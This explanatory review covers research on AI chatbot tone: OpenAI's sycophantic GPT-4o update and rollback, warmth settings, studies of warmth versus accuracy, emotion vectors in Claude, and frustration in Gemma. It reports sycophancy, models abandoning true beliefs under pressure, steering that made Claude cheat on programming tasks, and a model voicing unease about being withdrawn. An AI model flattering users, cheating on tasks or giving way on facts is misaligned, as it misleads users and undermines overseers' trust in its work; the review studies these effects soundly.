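OpenAI's tests before the launch failed to catch the new version's sycophancy. Users in a small live trial seemed to like the version, and the automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Meta's aggressive chatbot earned the most hearts of the three but had the lowest helpfulness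 score, so it too would have looked good in a test that counted only hearts. A company that trains a model on users' immediate approval needs another measure to tell whether the training has gone too far.

OpenAI made the repair in two stages. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, which altered the model's instructions but not its weights, or parameters. On Monday it began replacing the weights by restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about a day.

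Anyone who had sent the same neutral prompts to ChatGPT on Saturday, early on Monday and on Wednesday could have compared the effects of the new system prompt and the rollback. OpenAI says the new system prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurements of tone at any stage. It also doesn't say whether that prompt stayed in place after the rollback, so even a before-and-after comparison of the weights would be uncertain.

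### Warmth as a setting

OpenAI did not simply make ChatGPT colder after the rollback. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company introduced a model that was "warmer by default". Three months later it described an update as more measured. These are the main changes in tone that OpenAI announced from then until mid-2026:

| Date | Model | OpenAI's description | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | warmer and more conversational by default | new model, for ChatGPT and the API |
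| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | more conversational, better at adapting its tone | ChatGPT's system prompt |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | more measured and grounded | ChatGPT and the API |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing | ChatGPT |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | better follow-up tone, fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | ChatGPT |
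| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | more natural in everyday conversation | ChatGPT and the API |

OpenAI mentions changing the system prompt only in the January entry. The February and May updates probably involved the model's weights, because they also reached the API, where programmers write their own system prompts. OpenAI doesn't give enough detail about the two March updates to tell what changed.

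Users can also change the instructions. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI expanded the choice of personalities to eight, including Friendly, Professional, Efficient and Cynical. These work by adding different instructions to the system prompt, according to *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities*. Roth reported in *ChatGPT will now let you pick how nice it is* that a later setting lets users choose more or less warmth and enthusiasm, or keep the default. Two people who ask the same model the same neutral question may therefore get answers in different tones because their settings differ.

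Personality settings can distort measurements of the product as a whole. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Such words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and the company found them especially often among users of the "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt. An average over all users would have hidden that connection, and could hide a similar one for compliments or hedges.

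It is also unclear how far "warmer by default" applies to neutral prompts. OpenAI's evidence is a few pairs of replies that it selected, and the two it uses to illustrate warmth answer a stressed user and one who has spilled coffee before a meeting. The page includes one neutral prompt, a request to explain two baseball statistics. GPT-5's reply starts by introducing a "no-nonsense explainer", whereas GPT-5.1 Thinking's starts with "Nice, nerd stat time" and a cap emoji. The tone differs, but one example isn't enough to show that the newer model is warmer by default on neutral prompts.

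By contrast, Findeis and colleagues found GPT-5.1-Chat less enthusiastic and less complimentary than GPT-5-Chat. Both findings could be right if the new warmth consists mainly of sympathy, which ordinary prompts seldom call for. ChatGPT's own instructions may also add warmth that a test outside the app would miss.

Release notes are not a complete record of changes in tone, because a new model can sound different without an announcement saying so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to written tone or personality between mid-August and the end of October 2026, although ChatGPT began moving to GPT-6 during October.

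### How far eight system prompts move tone

Isolating the effect of instructions requires changing them while keeping the model's weights the same. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried eight system prompts on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Four form a scale from "minimal", which forbids emotional language and pleasantries, through "light" and "moderate", which allow increasing friendliness, to "extreme", which makes emotional connection the highest priority. A fifth, "global warmth", tells the model to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. The other three call for warmth only where it suits the situation or does not compromise accuracy.

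GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5. The table also shows accuracy on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K test) and trivia (TriviaQA).

| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: empathy | GPT-4o mini: maths | GPT-4o mini: trivia | Llama: empathy | Llama: maths | Llama: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 91.5% | 73.2% | 3.47 | 39.0% | 66.4% |
| Light | 3.91 | 89.6% | 74.0% | 3.75 | 43.6% | 69.2% |
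| Moderate | 4.18 | 87.8% | 74.0% | 4.04 | 39.4% | 68.8% |
| Extreme | 4.73 | 86.1% | 72.0% | 4.69 | 39.0% | 70.2% |
| Global warmth | 4.34 | 84.6% | 62.0% | 4.67 | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Selective empathy | 3.35 | 90.4% | 74.6% | 3.64 | 35.6% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy first | 3.79 | 88.6% | 73.0% | 3.78 | 45.3% | 68.0% |
| Guardrailed warmth | 3.79 | 90.1% | 73.6% | 3.77 | 33.3% | 67.0% |

In both models, empathy is more than one point higher under the extreme prompt than under the minimal prompt, on a scale that spans only four points. A few sentences of instructions can therefore change tone substantially. They can also go too far. The selective prompt, which tells the model not to add "unnecessary warmth" to factual answers, made GPT-4o mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did, even with people asking about their mental health.

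The effects on accuracy are harder to attribute to warmth. GPT-4o mini's mathematics score falls steadily as the prompts get warmer, by 5.4 points from minimal to extreme. But its trivia score falls by 11.2 points under global warmth and only 1.2 under the extreme prompt, which produced more empathy. The trivia test accepts only answers that match the reference wording, so the chatty style specified in the global warmth prompt may have caused some right answers to be marked wrong.

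The global warmth prompt also greatly changed Llama's test scores. It raised the model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because, as Shi and colleagues suggest, the longer, more detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning. But it halved the model's score on a test of medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%.

None of these conditions measures a default tone, because every condition used a system prompt, and even the minimal one included an instruction about tone. The empathy questions also come from people seeking counselling, where a warm reply is far more fitting than it is for a neutral prompt.

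### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher made the best-known case that training models to be warm makes them less accurate, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT, after rewriting ChatGPT's replies to be warm. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'.

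Shi and colleagues object that the training data was chat, while the tests were mostly factual questions. Training a model on one kind of text can make it worse at another, whatever the tone. To separate this effect from that of tone, they rebuilt the dataset with more conversations (15,870) from the same public collection and made three versions. They kept ChatGPT's original replies in the "no-tone" version. For the "warm" version, they rewrote every reply with the global-warmth prompt, and for the "adaptive" version, they rewrote the replies in a direct, firm, professional or warm tone to suit each request. They then trained three small models on each version with identical settings.

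The next table shows how scores changed from the untrained model on the four tests Ibrahim and colleagues used, and on empathy. Each cell lists the no-tone version first and the warm version second. Changes in accuracy and honesty are in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
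| Medical exam questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | −0.22 / +0.81 | −0.91 / +0.05 | −0.36 / +0.94 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Over the first three rows, the warm models averaged only 0.4 points better than the no-tone models. If Shi and colleagues had trained only on the warm replies, they could easily have attributed the losses to warmth.

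The no-tone models are also the right baseline for empathy. The warm Qwen model scored only 0.05 points higher than its untrained version, but 0.96 higher than the no-tone version, which is close to the gain for Llama (1.03) and not far below the gain for DeepSeek (1.30). The global-warmth prompt alone raised Llama's score by 1.19, about as much as training it on thousands of replies rewritten with that instruction.

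However, the no-tone and warm replies differ in more than tone. The original replies came from a version of ChatGPT from 2023 or earlier, and the warm ones were rewritten, which could also have corrected or polished them. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rewrites. Without a neutral rewrite, a benefit from polishing could have hidden any harm from warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues did have such a control. They trained some of their models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and those models stayed about as accurate as the originals. A mismatch between chat data and factual tests should have harmed those models too, so it can't easily explain the whole effect. The two studies also used different models, and their amounts of data differed about tenfold. Ibrahim and colleagues included GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion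 parameters. Heavy training on old chat replies may damage small models whatever the tone, and warmth may cause additional errors in other models.

Shi and colleagues ran a second experiment to compare tones more cleanly. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 4,803 prompts, one in the global-warmth style and one in a tone suited to the type of request. The prompts were mostly of the same kinds as those in their tests. This time, global warmth changed accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medical exam questions by at most three points in any of the three models.

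Results differed on the test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, and whether those beliefs are true. Uniform warmth lowered the score by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the warm ones, respectively. The test has only 125 items, but the direction is the same in all three models. Tone may not be the whole reason, because the adaptive data used a firm tone for prompts that invite sycophancy, and a firm reply may also differ in stance, correcting a user where a warm one would agree.

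The small loss of accuracy in this experiment also came with little extra warmth, at least towards people seeking counselling. Empathy scores in that test rose by 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, but fell by 0.39 for Qwen. The gain was clearer on everyday and factual questions, where GPT-4o's rating of Llama's empathy rose from 0.50 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Warmth might reduce accuracy more when users are emotional, so Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 test questions. The original Llama's trivia score fell by 4 points, the warm version's by 5 and the adaptive version's by 3. In medical reasoning, the original lost 14 points, while the warm and adaptive versions each lost 4. Warm training did not make Llama clearly more sensitive to emotion. But the added sentences expressed feelings, not false beliefs, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found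 that warmth reduced accuracy more when the user stated a belief.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding a small Qwen2.5 model mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores for trivia and honesty under pressure each fell by about 6 points and its mathematics score did not change. They report only one run and no control model trained the same way without the empathy reward. The additional training itself could have caused the losses, which is the same objection they raise against Ibrahim and colleagues.

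## Emotion representations and sentiment before and after post-training

Most of the training experiments above began with a model that was already an assistant, so they can't show how a base model's tone changes when it becomes one. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model by measuring activity inside the models instead of scoring text. Post-training had shifted that activity towards "brooding" and "reflective" and away from "enthusiastic" and "playful", which is surprising if RLHF makes assistants cheerful.

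### Building an emotion vector from stories

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as an activation. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the patterns in these numbers that accompany particular emotions, in four steps:

1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms.
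2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is the emotion vector.
4. They removed from every vector the main directions in which activations also vary in emotionless dialogues.

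Suppose a model's activations contained two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 1) over brooding stories, (3, 2) over calm ones and (1, 6) over playful ones. The overall average is (3, 3). Subtracting it from each emotion's average gives vectors of (2, −2) for brooding, (0, −1) for calm and (−2, 3) for playful.

Cosine similarity then measures how closely a new activation, h, points in the same direction as a vector, v:

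cosine similarity = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If h is (3, −1), its similarity is 0.89 to brooding, 0.32 to calm and −0.79 to playful. Real values are much closer to 0 because an activation encodes much besides emotion. The averages for Claude and its base model lie between about −0.04 and 0.05.

Step 3 makes the scores relative. Because the three vectors add up to zero, their dot products with any activation do too (8, 1 and −9 here). If the scores for some emotions rise, others must fall. The method can therefore show which emotions rose relative to the others, but not whether a model became more emotional overall.

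The stories can't name the emotion, but they still contain plenty of related vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested stories written from the same instructions, using fixed word vectors that ignore context. Averaging the vectors of a story's words identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. An emotion vector may therefore partly reflect typical words, but it can't reflect only words. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), when a user mentions taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, although only the number in the message changes.

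### Reading the vectors just before the reply

For the comparison, each prompt consisted of a user's message followed by "Assistant:". Sofroniew and colleagues recorded the activation at the colon, after the model had processed the message but before it began its reply. Emotion scores at this point predict the scores during the reply, so they give some indication of its tone.

The researchers divided the prompts into neutral control questions and psychologically challenging or emotionally charged ones. One charged prompt praises the model extravagantly, and another asks how it feels about the prospect of Anthropic withdrawing it. They measured the base and final models with the same vectors and correlated the results across emotions:

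| What they correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Base and final scores, neutral prompts | 0.83 |
| Base and final scores, charged prompts | 0.67 |
| Change on neutral prompts and change on charged prompts | 0.90 |

The first two figures mean that emotions with relatively high scores in the base model mostly kept them after post-training, though less consistently on charged prompts. The third is the most informative for explaining default tone. To see why, compare two invented ways in which post-training could change a model:

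| Emotion | Change on neutral prompts | Charged prompts, general change | Charged prompts, selective change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Calm | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Angry | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Playful | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Correlation with neutral prompts | – | 0.90 | 0.38 |

In the selective case, training mainly teaches the model to stay calm when a conversation becomes difficult, so its changes on neutral prompts do little to predict its changes on charged ones. In the general case, training raises and lowers much the same emotions whatever the user asks. Claude's correlation of 0.90 fits the general case. In the additive model, post-training would mostly change the model effect, with little interaction between the training and the user's message.

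The evidence for this is good but weaker than the correlation alone would imply. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, which were somewhat larger on charged prompts. The 171 emotions are also far from independent, since a model that scores higher on "gloomy" will nearly always score higher on "melancholy". Hollowell (2026) notes in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that just two dimensions accounted for about 41% of the variation among the original vectors.

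The changes could also come from how the prompts end. Every prompt ends with the same word and a colon, which the final model has learned to treat as the start of its turn. If that learning shifted the activation at the colon by a fixed amount, the changes would correlate strongly even if the replies sounded no different. Sofroniew and colleagues found larger differences in later layers, which they expect to reflect the tone of the planned reply, but a fixed shift could also grow in later layers. Measuring the same vectors throughout the replies would be a better test.

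### More brooding, less playful and still empathetic

These are some of the average scores over all the prompts, both neutral and charged:

| Emotion | Base model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Thankful | 0.020 | 0.039 | +0.019 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
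| Cheerful | 0.014 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards less positive (lower-valence) and less energetic (lower-arousal) emotions. They suggest that training may have discouraged both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

The full list supports the point about arousal better than the one about valence. Most of the largest increases are for unpleasant emotions, but "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" also rose, while "spiteful", "smug" and "vindictive" fell along with "cheerful". "Empathetic" had the highest score of all 171 emotions in both models, and it increased. Scores for different emotions aren't strictly comparable, but this pattern is as consistent with serious sympathy as with gloom. If it reflects sympathy,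 post-training may have replaced cheerful warmth with a more serious kind.

### The base model was already courteous

Sofroniew and colleagues also publish both models' replies to three of the charged prompts. When a user calls the model basically perfect, both models turn down the compliment, the base model more graciously. It says it is "flattered by your kind words", while the final model says that it appreciates the intent but disagrees, and that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

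In another prompt, a user has stopped talking to most people and relies on the model instead. The base model's reply includes the phrase "honored by your trust" before it expresses concern about the user's isolation. The final model's reply expresses concern almost immediately and mentions "warning signs I can't ignore". When asked about being withdrawn, the base model answers that it would "accept that decision", while the final model answers that it finds "something unsettling about obsolescence".

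These replies are strong evidence that a model can sound polite before any post-training, at least when the prompt puts it in the role of an assistant. They are weaker evidence of how much post-training changes the replies, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose prompts on which the emotion scores had changed a lot. Also, none of the three prompts is neutral.

The base model may have learned its courtesy from text by or about AI assistants rather than from ordinary human manners. In the third reply, it describes itself as an assistant made by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". The user had mentioned Anthropic but not that phrase, which the company uses to describe its aims, so the model evidently learned it in pretraining. The pretraining text may also contain conversations with earlier chatbots. A recent base model could therefore have learned an assistant's manner from chatbots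 that had already been post-trained, in which case any before-and-after comparison would understate the total effect of post-training on tone.

### How far the vectors can stand in for tone

Emotion vectors have some influence on wording. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. More of the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic. For example, it told a user who claimed to paint the future that the paintings were a gift. Less of the vector made its replies harsher. But steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often on programming tasks, sometimes without any emotional wording in its text, so changing activations can change a model's behaviour without changing its tone.

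The emotion vectors respond to emotion in the user or a fictional character as well as in the planned reply. A higher "sad" score after post-training could therefore mean that the model represents a user's distress more strongly, not that its reply will sound sad. This matters less on neutral prompts, which involve no distress.

The comparison also assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models, although the researchers built the vectors from the final model's activations. If the base model represents brooding in a slightly different direction, its score will be too low, and some of the apparent increase will be measurement error. Sofroniew and colleagues point to other evidence that Claude's representations are stable across post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which studied other models, found that base models already contain the emotional information but that alignment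 training reorganises it.

Hollowell found similar vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B by repeating the procedure with new stories written by Claude. The main dimension of Gemma's emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Post-training therefore isn't needed to create such vectors. But Hollowell did not test a post-trained Gemma, so the shift towards brooding has been found only in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Post-training may affect other models differently. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that it made emotion vectors much more distinct in the smaller of two Llama models and had no effect on them in Mistral 7B.

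### The assistant's many tone features

Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of emotions, few of which describe a manner of speaking. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead searched a post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, for whatever distinguishes its assistant from other speakers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and each often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

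The model produced 42,500 short replies as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or as the author of a story. Danilov and colleagues kept the features that were often active around the start of a reply or on the words "you" and "I", and that were more active for some speakers than others. To find out what each feature does, they strengthened and weakened it, had a language model describe the effect on the text, and checked the descriptions by hand.

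The study found only 5 tone features in the early layer it examined, but 48 in a middle layer and 36 in a later one. Some of those active for the assistant are listed below, with the assistant's percentage share of each feature's total activity across the assistant and the four characters. An even split would give 20%.

| Layer | Tone features of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Early | conversational (34%), warm (33%) |
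| Middle | colloquial (100%), self-deprecating (62%), melancholic (60%), hesitant (39%) |
| Late | formal (100%), humble (95%), casual (94%), affectionate (58%), enthusiastic (45%) |

The list includes both positive politeness (warm, affectionate) and something close to negative politeness (hesitant, humble). It also includes opposites such as formal and casual. Danilov and colleagues found no single feature that imposes only the assistant's style. Training could therefore make an assistant both less enthusiastic and more hesitant, and a single score for tone would hide both changes.

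One feature makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings. It was active in 99.7% of the assistant's replies and at least 99.5% of each character's, but in none of the stories. Every message to the assistant and the characters expressed one of 25 emotions, so sympathy was nearly always suitable. These figures therefore don't show whether the feature is active by default. Danilov and colleagues wrote the messages by adding emotion to 100 neutral ones, and could have tested this by running the neutral ones too.

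Another feature is associated with theatrical wording, such as stage directions. It was active in 4.3% of the assistant's replies overall but in 23% of replies to users who expressed stress about their own situation. An average over a whole set of emotionally charged prompts could miss this interaction between the model and the user's emotion.

Danilov and colleagues found comparable assistant features in Llama 3.1 8B, including one for emotional validation. They did not test a base model from either family, so their results don't show which stage of training produced the assistant's tone.

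### Summaries that lose their feeling

Text scored for sentiment gives more direct evidence about the effect of RLHF. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using only source texts with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They trained the models first on example summaries and then on human preferences, using either PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

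PPO looks for summaries that maximise

reward − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. DPO has a β with a similar role. A sentiment classifier scored the summaries, and Krasitskii and colleagues calculated the variance of the scores:

| Training | β | Variance of sentiment | Change |
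|---|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

Krasitskii and colleagues summarise the reduction as 30–40% for PPO, but their own figures range from 12% to 65%.

Lower variance in sentiment scores can mean that the texts are more neutral or just that their scores are more alike. Four summaries that score −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.05, and so do four very cheerful ones that score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average would distinguish the two cases. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and gave those written before RLHF an average of 3.4 for expressiveness, compared with 2.1 for those written after it. This suggests that the summaries probably did become more neutral, although 50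 pairs is a small sample.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the effect to the penalty because variance fell as β rose, but this explanation is less convincing than the effect itself. If β were large enough, the new model would be identical to the starting one and have a variance of 0.210. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve variance, and the paper doesn't explain why the opposite happened. The researchers also attribute about 82% of the pressure against emotional words to the penalty. In their table, however, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training add up to 1. The 0.82 therefore seems to mean that 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative, which doesn't show that the penalty had more influence than the reward.

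Because the result comes from summarization, it is limited evidence about chat. A summary can lose the emotion in its source, but there is no user to thank or encourage. Huber and Niklaus likewise found that models made English texts slightly more neutral when rewriting them. Meta's experiment with hearts also used reinforcement learning, but its chatbot became more cheerful. Reinforcement learning can evidently shift tone in either direction. The difference most likely comes from what the reward favours, though the tasks also differed.

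### Opposite changes in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo

The clearest way to test whether post-training shifts emotional expression in a single direction is to score text from several base models and their post-trained versions under the same conditions. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) did this for expressions of distress in *Gemma Needs Help*, after noticing that Gemma 3 27B sometimes responds with apologies, despair and eventually incoherent text in capital letters when its answers are repeatedly rejected.

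A base model may not answer a chat message, so Soligo and colleagues gave every model the opening of a reply to continue. They took 20 frustrated replies by Gemma and cut them off either after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, or at the first emotional words. Claude paraphrased the openings to make them less typical of Gemma's style. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B then wrote 50 continuations of each opening. Another model scored these for frustration from 0 to 10.

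The three base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration, and none averaged above 1.5 on numerical puzzles. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. After a neutral opening, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base model and none for post-trained Qwen or OLMo.

The openings still came from Gemma's replies, which may have made it easier for Gemma to continue in the same tone. That could exaggerate the increase in Gemma's frustration, but it doesn't explain why frustration fell in the other two models. Distress after failure is also very different from the tone of an answer to a neutral question about coffee. The increase in Gemma was also easy to reverse. Training it with DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3% in the researchers' wider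 tests.

Those wider tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after eight turns of an impossible puzzle, fewer than 1% of its replies scored 5 or more, and its most emotional wording was an occasional "ugh". Its higher internal scores for "gloomy" and "sad" evidently don't make it sound distressed, at least in this situation.

Post-training therefore doesn't always shift tone in the same direction. It made one model's text more distressed and two other models' text less distressed, though all three had similar starting points. Within Claude, it raised the scores of some pleasant emotions and lowered those of others.
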